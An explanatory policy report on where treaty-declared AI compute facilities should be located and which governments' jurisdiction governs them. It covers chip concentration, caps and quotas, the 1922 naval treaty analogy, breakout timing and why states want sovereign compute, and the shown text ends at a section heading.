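# Where declared AI compute facilities should sit and whose jurisdiction governs them

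## What declared AI compute is and who can claim authority over it

Declared AI compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that a state has reported under an international agreement and opened to outside monitoring. Companies train advanced AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and many proposals to limit the technology begin with those chips. Under these proposals, states would gather the chips into declared facilities, which are data centres that appear on a shared register and that inspectors can visit. Each facility is located in a host state, but the company that runs it (the operator), its customers and the makers of its chips may all come from elsewhere. When the governments involved are in dispute, it matters a great deal which of them can give orders at the facility.

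No such agreement is in force, and the political prospects for one are poor. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he said America must stay ahead of China, and that the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might not be achievable. Still, in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Companies are meanwhile building the sites, and *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) warns that today's investments may create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse.

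### Why limits on AI lead to declared facilities

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by scientific advisers, argues for starting with hardware because chips fill buildings and draw electricity, which makes them harder to hide than data and algorithms, which are files that people can copy. It also argues that developers cannot do without computing power, since the amount used to train the most advanced systems has doubled about every six months for a decade.

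Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a reason to act at the training stage. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model, so a government that waits until a dangerous model exists has far more places to search. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to lead to human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty adds that very few companies supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and the machines TSMC uses come only from the Dutch company ASML.

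The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps) and monitor runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues acknowledge that few governments are ready for such a halt. Milder rules would still need many of the same mechanisms. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes only that companies report how they divide their computing between research and other uses, and let auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that even then, a company could evade nearly any limit by doing the forbidden work on computers that nobody effectively monitors.

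Scher and colleagues set the threshold for declaration at 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Any set of chips that exceeds this threshold in speed or memory is a "covered chip cluster". Chips count as one set if they share a location, sit in machines joined by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. So three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are enough. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all hobbyists fall below the threshold.

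The threshold of sixteen H100s follows from the limits on training. At half their top speed in a low-precision number format, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they reach 10²² operations in a little over seven days and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore do training that ought to be monitored, but forbidden training would take impractically long.

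The line seems unlikely to stay there. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year, and Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. The draft would restrict research to slow this down. If the restrictions failed, the line would have to fall to cover smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to locate, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

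Article V of the draft, on consolidation, gives each state 120 days to find its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register of their chips by location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial number. The state must renew the register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead. Each transfer needs approval from the Coalition Technical Body, an international agency that coordinates the monitoring and answers to an Executive Council. The United States and China are the council's initial members, and each can veto the agency's actions.

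Scher and colleagues reject, for now, leaving chips scattered and monitoring them remotely, because present chips lack security features that a suspicious rival could trust. Work they cite estimated that developing such features would take two to five years, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Inspectors therefore have to be on site, and they cannot be in thousands of places. The drafters are also concerned about breakout, a state's attempt to build the forbidden system before anyone can stop it. Chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, as a last resort, to disable.

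### What the draft settles and what it leaves open

Under Article V of the draft, each state consolidates chips "within their jurisdiction" while the technical body oversees the work, so nearly all chips remain in their current country. Large data centres stay in place and in private ownership if they accept monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. For the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could rely on its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. Article V does not cap any one state's share of the chips.

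*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that an international organisation concentrate most frontier compute, the large clusters on which companies develop and run the most capable models, in a small number of secure facilities. The MIRI draft requires much less of governments, but its weak point is the withdrawal clause. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, during which the technical body may take steps to ensure that the state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The chips would remain on the departing state's territory during those twelve months, so the steps would depend on its cooperation. If it refused, the other states could impose sanctions and, if those failed, carry out the narrow cyber or military operations that the draft permits as a last resort.

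Scher and colleagues concede that if large stocks of chips survive, breakout might be too quick for others to prevent. If states scrapped the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would still keep the chips because people want to go on using existing AI, so it matters who could take control of a facility, and how.

### Four levers over a facility

A state can control a data centre through the territory it sits on, its operator's nationality, the outside supplies it needs, or technical keys that determine whether its chips run. Of these, international law covers territory and nationality most fully.

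Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over persons, property and conduct within its borders. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), an entry in a standard encyclopedia of international law, distinguishes the authority to make rules from the authority to judge disputes and the authority to enforce compliance. States often make rules about events abroad, and international law tolerates this where they have a sufficient connection to the matter. But in the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. The United States may therefore pass a law about a data centre in Malaysia, but it needs Malaysia's consent to send marshals to close it, whereas Malaysia can send its own police without any other state's consent.

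The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own nationals wherever they act, and Kamminga notes that it covers companies as well as people. An operator's home government can therefore order it to keep records, refuse a customer or shut down a site abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call operators "jurisdictional hooks" for this reason. They collected public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value, which they used as a proxy for computing power. The figure is rough because they could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value, but it means that a government can pay for a data centre at home whose operator is still subject to another government's orders.

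A supplier can influence a data centre that depends on its chips without having authority over the site. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes data centres accepting American national-security checks in exchange for chips that Washington controls. The supplier has the most influence before delivery. Barnett judges it considerably easier to track new chips than chips already sold, and a host that seizes a working cluster keeps its computing power until the parts wear out. Withholding spare parts would therefore hurt the host only slowly. Using software updates to add restrictions is weaker still because, as Scher and colleagues observe, the owner can decline to install them.

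A government could in principle use hardware controls to immediately stop a distant cluster that its host state had seized. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor that could control what a chip does and which other chips it may work with, in an enclosure that destroys the processor if someone tampers with it. The paper also describes chips that would prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world and signing each answer with a secret key, though anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake its location. Few states would welcome a foreign off-switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) records the objection that such schemes entrench American dominance, and contrasts them with nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency works by the consent of states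 and cannot disable a plant from afar.

A government can have a valid legal claim over a site without controlling it. Several governments can hold such claims over the same site, and Richardson and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. Kamminga describes how the United States tried in 1982 to stop foreign firms from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 to penalise foreign firms that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. It eventually suspended enforcement of both measures after allies protested and passed laws to block them. A data centre's staff would be in a harder position than those firms because the host's police could reach them. If the home government ordered them to shut down and the host ordered them to carry on, the host would probably get its way, at least until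 something broke that only a foreign supplier could replace.

### One company, several governments

A 2025 dispute shows how jurisdiction can overlap among friendly states. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, used Microsoft's cloud to store an archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls, and press investigations traced the archive to a data centre in the Netherlands. In a statement carried by Daily Sabah, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, confirmed that the Israeli defence ministry had used Microsoft storage there. The Netherlands had territorial jurisdiction over the building, and the United States had nationality jurisdiction over Microsoft. A civil-liberties group also filed a complaint in Ireland because Microsoft has its European headquarters there, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*.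 Israel could command its own unit but had no authority over the site.

In the published accounts, none of these governments cut off the service. Microsoft did so in September 2025, under its own terms of service, after the press reports and a review. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, interprets the episode as a sign of technology companies' growing power to limit what states do. According to Guardian reporting quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have already moved the archive out of the Netherlands, within days of the first article. A customer could move an AI model as easily, since the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, but could not do the same with racks of chips. In a dispute over a declared facility,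 the host would therefore be left with the hardware.

The American position is weaker when the operator is not American. In March 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance was arranging to use a large cluster of Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Aolani, a Malaysian cloud company. The United States controlled the supply of chips but had no authority over the territory or the operator. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) points out that the American rules restricted where chips could go but not necessarily who could use them there. China had authority over ByteDance but not over the machines. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, Aolani told reporters that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim to them.

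### Seven arrangements and four tests

Governments that wanted to place declared compute more deliberately could divide control over it in several ways. They could keep national facilities, as the MIRI draft assumes. A state could host a site under conditions that a foreign power sets in return for chips, as with the planned American-backed campus in the United Arab Emirates. A neutral state could host facilities for others, perhaps under a treaty that shields the servers from its own authorities. A foreign power could run an enclave modeled on an overseas military base, where a treaty divides legal authority over the troops between the two states. An international body could administer the site. Host and owner could split control, so that the chips run only while both consent. Or rivals such as the United States and China could each keep part of their compute on the other's soil.

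Four tests separate these arrangements:

- **Host leverage.** How much could the host extract by threatening to seize the site or shut it down? Brookings' researchers expect such leverage to be hard to unwind, because relocation costs so much.
- **Inspector access.** Can inspectors get in when the host, the operator or the owner would prefer that they did not? Barnett expects trouble over military sites in particular.
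- **Legal protection.** Does the law cover the building, the machines, the data and the staff, or only some of them? The usual forms are inviolability, which bars the host's officials from entering without consent, and immunity from its courts.
- **Concentration.** Does one government end up in command of most of the world's frontier compute? A map of data centres cannot answer this alone. A site in the Gulf that an American company runs on American chips adds to the host's share by territory and to the American share by nationality and supply.

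## National facilities and the uneven spread of AI chips

The MIRI draft assumes the simplest arrangement, in which each state declares the chips already on its soil and keeps them there, under its own police and courts. Control then depends on where the chips already are, and two countries hold most of them.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15 per cent. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of where companies build data centres and why, reports that the European Union had less than 5 per cent that year. Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than one cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic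 share. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large AI site in operation, and governments in that position would have very little to declare.

Epoch AI could count only the clusters it could identify, and China discloses little about its own. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who used the same data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture, so Epoch AI has since used customs records to trace where they go next. The resulting estimate, dated October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising and was 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*,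 a Taiwanese news report on the estimate.

何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but 10 per cent by computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and American export controls keep the best ones out. A treaty that counted chips would give China a much larger recorded share than one that counted H100-equivalents, so negotiators would have reason to fight over which unit to use.

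Smuggling makes the Chinese figure even more uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, implying a stock of some two million. One sign of the trade is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A complete Chinese register would thus list hundreds of thousands of chips that reached the country in breach of American law. Inspectors would most want to see these chips, but China would have a motive to omit them unless Washington promised to overlook their origin.

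Counting by owner gives a similar result. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Google alone holds about a quarter. The counts by location and by owner overlap but differ, since some American-owned chips sit abroad and some chips in America belong to others. Neither count measures who uses the chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, note that customers can reach many of these systems remotely through cloud services, as ByteDance planned to do with its cluster in Malaysia.

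### American reach beyond American soil

The study by Richardson and colleagues is the best available evidence on how many facilities outside the United States have American operators. In 2024 the researchers asked an AI search engine the same question about government-backed computing projects for each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand, and searched industry databases where the engine found nothing. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, together worth $360 billion.

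Few projects disclose how many chips they hold, so the researchers weighted them by investment. American companies account for 48 per cent of the projects by value but 18 per cent by count, because they run the big ones. Among projects described as being for AI, their share of the value rises to 56 per cent. The method assumes that a dollar buys the same computing power everywhere, although construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. It also treats planned projects the same as working ones, and 12 per cent of the projects had run into serious trouble such as delay or cancellation.

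From this Richardson and colleagues estimate the total American reach, by which they mean the share of world compute over which Washington could claim authority through either territory or an operator:

reach = share on American soil + (share elsewhere × part of it that American companies operate)

The first term comes from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm that puts 54 per cent of capacity in the United States. That gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or 76 per cent, and 80 per cent with the figure for AI projects. However, Synergy measured all the very large data centres of cloud companies, and much of that capacity is not used for AI. Epoch AI's shares for AI clusters are closer to what a treaty would cover. If those shares replace Synergy's, the result depends on whether the 48 per cent applies to China.

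| Compute by location | 48% applied outside China only | 48% applied to all non-US compute |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025: US 75%, China 15%, others 10% | 80% | 87% |
| Since 2022: US 72%, China 10%, others 18% | 81% | 85% |

The sample includes too little of China's AI compute to apply the 48 per cent there. Read literally, the figure belongs in the right-hand column, since the 775 projects include some in China. But projects that Chinese companies run inside China make up only about 4 per cent of the recorded value, whereas China has three-fifths of the AI compute outside the United States on Epoch AI's 2025 figures. Applying the 48 per cent to China would attribute nearly half of its clusters to American companies, and the study offers no evidence for that. The data support about 80 per cent.

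That figure is more reliable than the data behind it. Even if American companies ran every site without a known operator, the 2025 total would rise only to 83 per cent, because so little compute lies outside the United States and China. But the sources are not directly comparable, because the operator data end in the third quarter of 2024 and are in dollars, including money not yet spent, while Epoch AI measures the performance of machines in 2025 or deliveries up to 2026.

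Few facilities are fully national, with a host and an operator from the same state. Richardson and colleagues found that domestic operators accounted for only 11 per cent of the value outside the United States, though this category excludes Chinese companies in China. In 26 countries, all the value they could tie to an American or Chinese operator belonged to American ones. If those governments declared their facilities as national, Washington would still have influence over the people who run them.

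### How a cap freezes the shares

A uniform cut in compute would not reduce the American lead in proportional terms. If every state gave up half its chips, the United States would go from 75 units to 37.5 and China from 15 to 7.5, which is still a ratio of five to one. The cut would also turn a lead that arose by accident of the market into a legal entitlement, since a state could no longer catch up by buying more chips.

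The table gives rough absolute numbers, in millions of H100-equivalents, to make the alternatives easier to compare. It applies Epoch AI's 2025 shares to the world's stock, which Stanford HAI (2026) puts at 17.1 million. The population row divides half the world total in proportion to population.

| Rule | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Every state cuts by half | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
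| Equal ceiling at China's present level | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Quotas by population, half the present total | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

An equal ceiling would give the United States and China parity by requiring an 80 per cent cut from the United States and none from China. It would do nothing for most other states, because they have few chips and a ceiling permits states to own chips without supplying them. To prevent evasion, the ceiling would have to apply to both territory and operators. If it applied only to territory, American companies could move their surplus chips to Canada or the Gulf and keep running them, so the American share by operator would hardly fall. If it applied only to operators, the companies could sell sites to local partners and rent the capacity back.

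Quotas by population have the strongest claim to fairness, but no plausible American government would accept them. The United States would give up about 97 per cent of its compute and China more than 40 per cent. India's quota would be about 1.5 million, close to the total that now exists outside the United States and China. Most states with large quotas would lack the electricity, money or chips to fill them, so for years the main effect would be a very deep cut in the two leading countries' compute.

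Tradable quotas would ease this problem. States would receive allowances on some formula and could sell what they did not use, much as companies in the European Union trade permits to emit carbon dioxide. India could sell to American buyers, who would keep more of their data centres running, and the payments would give poorer states a stake in the agreement. But trade would move the chips back to whoever could pay, so concentration would return almost to its original level, though other states would be better compensated. This hardly matters for carbon, since a tonne does the same harm wherever it is emitted. The location of chips does matter if the worry is that one government commands most of the world's frontier compute. A limit on how many quotas one state may hold would address that worry, but it would amount to an equal ceiling.

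The starting date of a cap could matter as much as its formula. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and Stanford HAI estimates that the total stock has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At the latter pace, about 70 per cent of all compute is less than a year old. If the United States held 72 per cent when talks opened and kept taking 78 per cent of new chips, a cap that took effect a year later would freeze its share at 76 per cent. The United States would therefore gain by prolonging the talks, and everyone would have a reason to stockpile before the deadline. Negotiators could remove these incentives by setting the baseline at a past date, but they would then have to agree on records from a period without inspections.

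### The naval ratio of 1922

Governments have frozen an unequal balance of power by treaty before. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships and battlecruisers of five powers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, while France and Italy were allowed less. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had proposed basing each navy's allowance on its existing strength. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American figure but accepted 60, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had also read the cables in which Tokyo told its delegates how far they could compromise.

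The bargain worked for a while. The five navies scrapped ships, and the ratio for battleships held until the end of 1936. Competition shifted to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and a second treaty in 1930 extended the limits to cruiser fleets. Its ratios were more favorable to Japan overall, but many Japanese naval officers and nationalists regarded any inferior ratio as a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for all the major navies, the equal ceiling in the table above. The United States and Britain refused. Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the first treaty, and in 1937 it secretly began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship roughly twice the treaty's size limit.

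The ratio was not the only reason Japan abandoned the naval treaty. By 1934 Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and its army and navy had growing power over its governments. Even so, the case suggests what a weaker party may accept and for how long. Japan accepted 60 per cent because a fleet loses strength as it sails away from its bases, so with no new American fortresses nearby it could expect to hold its own waters. China would have about 20 per cent of America's compute, and distance would not protect it, because a model trained in Texas works equally well anywhere. China would need some other compensation, perhaps relief from export controls or a review of the ratio after a fixed period.

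Under the naval treaty, the other powers also had time to watch the politics and start building ships of their own. Japan had to give two years' notice before withdrawing, and it then needed four years to build the *Yamato*.

### Breakout from a state's own facilities

When a foreign company runs a data centre, a government that wants to misuse it must first replace or coerce the staff, get the passwords and face the owner's home government. The United States and China can skip these steps for most of their compute because the owner and operator answer to the host government. Either government could take control and keep inspectors out with an order to the company. Outsiders would therefore have the least standing to object in the countries with the most chips.

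Once the state has decided, the forbidden run itself could be short. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and suppose that it achieves half its top speed:

100,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 10²⁰ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

Developers often train with 16-bit numbers, which halves the chip's speed and makes the run take about 23 days. At either speed, the run could start and finish between two of the registers that the MIRI draft requires every 90 days. At the faster setting, the cluster would reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. Such a cluster is less than 1 per cent of the world's stock and about 5 per cent of China's.

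A training run of 10²⁶ operations is enough to produce a very capable model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than this, and many considerably less (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These totals include the training that follows a model's initial training on text, according to a clarification that a forum post attributes to Anthropic (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the models under the line had advanced the frontier of AI ability, and credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). The company once described 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation, but since June 2026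 it has recommended 10²⁵, which the cluster above would reach in 28 hours.

backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, since computers that nobody monitors may soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply on the same page points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. The commenter supposes 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable systems of 2026, and thinks that later improvements in method may already have cut the requirement to a third of that. On the example cluster, 3 × 10²⁶ operations with 16-bit numbers would take about 69 days, and the improved method would bring it back to 23. The objection is fair, but it buys weeks, and the savings from better algorithms keep eating them.

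Capping national chip stocks would add little warning time. Halving the cluster in the example lengthens the run only from 12 days to 23. To keep a state a full year away from 10²⁶ operations, a treaty would have to limit it to about 3,200 H100s, whereas China seems to have roughly two million H100-equivalents now. A year is a natural comparison because the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from having the material for one bomb. No cap that let a large economy keep using AI would provide close to a year. The warning time has to come from someone's ability to detect the run or stop it.

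In one respect, the arithmetic makes cheating look easier than it is. A final training run comes at the end of a long process, and a state that wants to go beyond known models also needs experiments, failed attempts, data and skilled people. These take longer, and some of them might expose the project. But the state would not have to rely on one cluster. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so a government could requisition chips that now serve ordinary cloud customers and run the experiments in parallel without interrupting its best companies.

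The main way left for outsiders to apply pressure would be to cut off the supply of chips, which would hurt China far more than the United States. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which also judges China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. But a cut-off would take years to have much effect, and the run in question takes weeks.

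The importance of the five-to-one ratio in a breakout depends on the kind of danger. If the danger is a model above some threshold of ability, both countries have many times the chips they need to build one, and the country with fewer chips is nearly as dangerous as the other. If the danger is a race in which more computing power lets a country train larger models and run more copies of them, the ratio could decide the outcome. China would then have good reason to refuse any freeze that left both countries' chips at home.

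### The case for keeping chips at home

National custody still has much in its favour, first of all that no country has to hand over its chips. To equalise US and Chinese stocks by moving chips, the United States would have to ship about five million H100-equivalents to its main rival, after years of export controls designed to prevent that. Moving the chips to neutral ground would be less offensive politically, but would require buildings and power there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied. They estimate that a one-year delay costs more than $500 million for a single 100-megawatt site, which is small by current standards. Until the new sites opened, the chips would keep running at home and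 inspectors would have to monitor them there, so any more ambitious arrangement would begin with a period of national custody.

An agreement based on national facilities also needs few signatures. The United States and China hold 82 to 90 per cent of AI compute by location, depending on the count, so an agreement between the two would cover most of the world's chips from the start. Each could apply the rules through its own courts and regulators, without placing its companies' property, or the military and commercial work running on it, within reach of the other's police. The naval powers did much the same when each scrapped its own ships.

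These advantages matter most in a modest agreement. If governments have promised only to report how they use their compute, as in Lifland's proposal, the other parties learn most of what they need to know when a state expels the auditors, and they can respond in kind. A ban on large training runs is much more demanding, because the other parties would need enough warning to act before a run finished. They might have two or three weeks if the host, owner and operator are on the same side.

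## Why governments want AI compute on their own soil

A state would find breakout harder if its chips sat in another country, because its own police could no longer take over the site. Most governments are nevertheless pursuing "sovereign AI", which usually means having computing power, and sometimes models, on national territory and under national law. A treaty that asked a state to keep its declared compute abroad, or at a site shared with other states, would have to address the reasons governments want it at home.

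### What governments hope to gain

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have the strongest reason to want AI compute at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a state which trains and runs its defence models on its own soil keeps control of the models, the data and the secrecy of the whole process. If the work runs abroad, someone else could slow or stop it in a crisis. Companies can do this as well as governments, as Microsoft did when it cut off its service to Israel's Unit 8200.

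Civilian users could lose access too. Unlike oil, AI services can't be stockpiled for an emergency, because they exist only while someone's machines are running. A foreign supplier might raise its prices, give scarce capacity to other customers or obey a sanctions order from its own government. This fear has some basis, since on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). The US wanted to stop China from getting the technology through third countries, so the Southeast Asian countries stand to lose chips because of a dispute between the US and China.

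Governments also want tax revenue, which data centres bring along with construction work and some permanent jobs. In the longer run, AI might shift income from wages, which every state can tax, to the profits of companies that may have no presence in the country. Hosting part of the industry could protect the tax base, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention local subsidiaries and negotiated revenue-sharing as other ways to do it. This reason for hosting compute therefore depends less on where the chips are than the others do.

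A host country also gains a say in the rules. A company that has spent billions on a site cannot easily leave, so the host can demand local partners, insist that data stay in the country and send in its own regulators. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect hosts to influence which safety tests models must pass, though they think the leading developers' home countries have the first claim.

At their most ambitious, governments hope to gain the kind of power that oil exporters have. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country or bloc that hosts a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure to a member of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states that limits production to influence the price. They think even a single-digit percentage would probably be enough to do real damage, provided that the host could credibly threaten to take it offline.

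Hosting AI compute gives a state less leverage than it seems while the supply of chips is growing so fast. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute grows 3.3-fold each year. At that pace, a host that switched off 5 per cent of the total would set the world back by about two weeks of growth. The company that had its main cluster there would suffer much more, but it would never build there again. A treaty that froze the world's stock would increase the host's leverage, and with it the incentive to host, because nobody could replace the lost compute with new chips.

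### What states are building

The European Union has the most elaborate programme but has achieved little so far. It first promised up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 AI chips, and now plans up to seven. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, but the EU did not open its call for bids until 30 July 2026. By comparison, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of them by December.

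Bids were originally due on 12 November (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). In October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). On 5 November the EU's supercomputing body moved the deadline for one of the two lots to 4 February 2027 (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026) to give member states time to commit money. The Commission wants the sites to operate by mid-2028, two and a half years after Abilene reached the same number of chips.

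The headline figure of €30 billion for the EU's AI gigafactories overstates the funding, since €20 billion of it would have to come from private companies. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), each site needs at least €4–5 billion, which the builders must raise themselves. The EU and the participating states promise only to buy computing time once the site is running. The EU limits its commitment to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and the states must at least match it. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, and another €4 billion depends on a budget it has not yet adopted. A promise of future purchases lowers the builders' risk but does not pay for the chips, which may help to explain the slow start.

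Other governments compete mainly on speed and tax. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that India was offering data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, worth more than half a billion dollars to an eligible 100-megawatt site. India would thus give up much of the tax revenue that is supposed to be a reason for hosting. The United Kingdom had announced AI Growth Zones with cheaper electricity, quicker planning decisions and grid connections up to five years earlier. France had announced €109 billion of investment commitments and was looking for sites it could approve quickly. It was also pursuing a data-centre venture of more than $30 billion with the United Arab Emirates, so some of the money behind France's plans is Emirati.

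The Gulf states want to sell computing power as well as use it. They have cheap energy, large sovereign wealth funds and officials who can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first, and a large American-backed campus is under way in the Emirates. Electricity supply may limit them, since the six Gulf monarchies generated a little over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, against about 1,900 in India and 4,300 in the United States.

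### What decides where data centres go

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what influences companies' decisions. It estimates the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, the Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia). The model counts equipment, construction, power, tax and revenue over twelve years, plus the site's remaining value at the end. It values an American site at roughly $10 billion and estimates how much of that each setback would cost the owner.

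| Change to the American site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

At full capacity the site would earn nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay postpones those earnings, so the loss is about 5.5 per cent of the site's value rather than a full year's revenue. Land and labour matter little, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the cost and sell at similar prices everywhere.

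The Emirates rank first, 3.5 per cent ahead of the United States, followed by Finland and Canada, with India fifth and Germany last. The order mostly follows the time from project approval to first operation, which is 34 months in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, nearly twice as long as in the Emirates. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and finishing a year sooner would lift India to second. Faster grid connections could therefore help India about as much as its tax holiday, without the lost tax revenue.

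The ranking leaves out the war with Iran. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues added a six-month delay, higher construction costs and war insurance, the Emirates fell 1.7 per cent below the United States. With a one-year delay and higher costs, they fell 7.8 per cent below it, to sixth place.

These estimates rely on public data because the industry keeps its best data private, and the modelers trust the trends more than any single figure. The timelines also leave out the early search for land and permits. Still, the results suggest that companies have only a weak commercial reason to keep compute in their home country. Building in Germany takes about 18 months longer than in the United States, and in the model a delay of that length costs an American site $877 million. A German company that cared only about profit would build in Finland or Canada. If Germany insists on sites at home, it does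 so for reasons other than profit, and a treaty would have to address those.

### The American threat to tax building abroad

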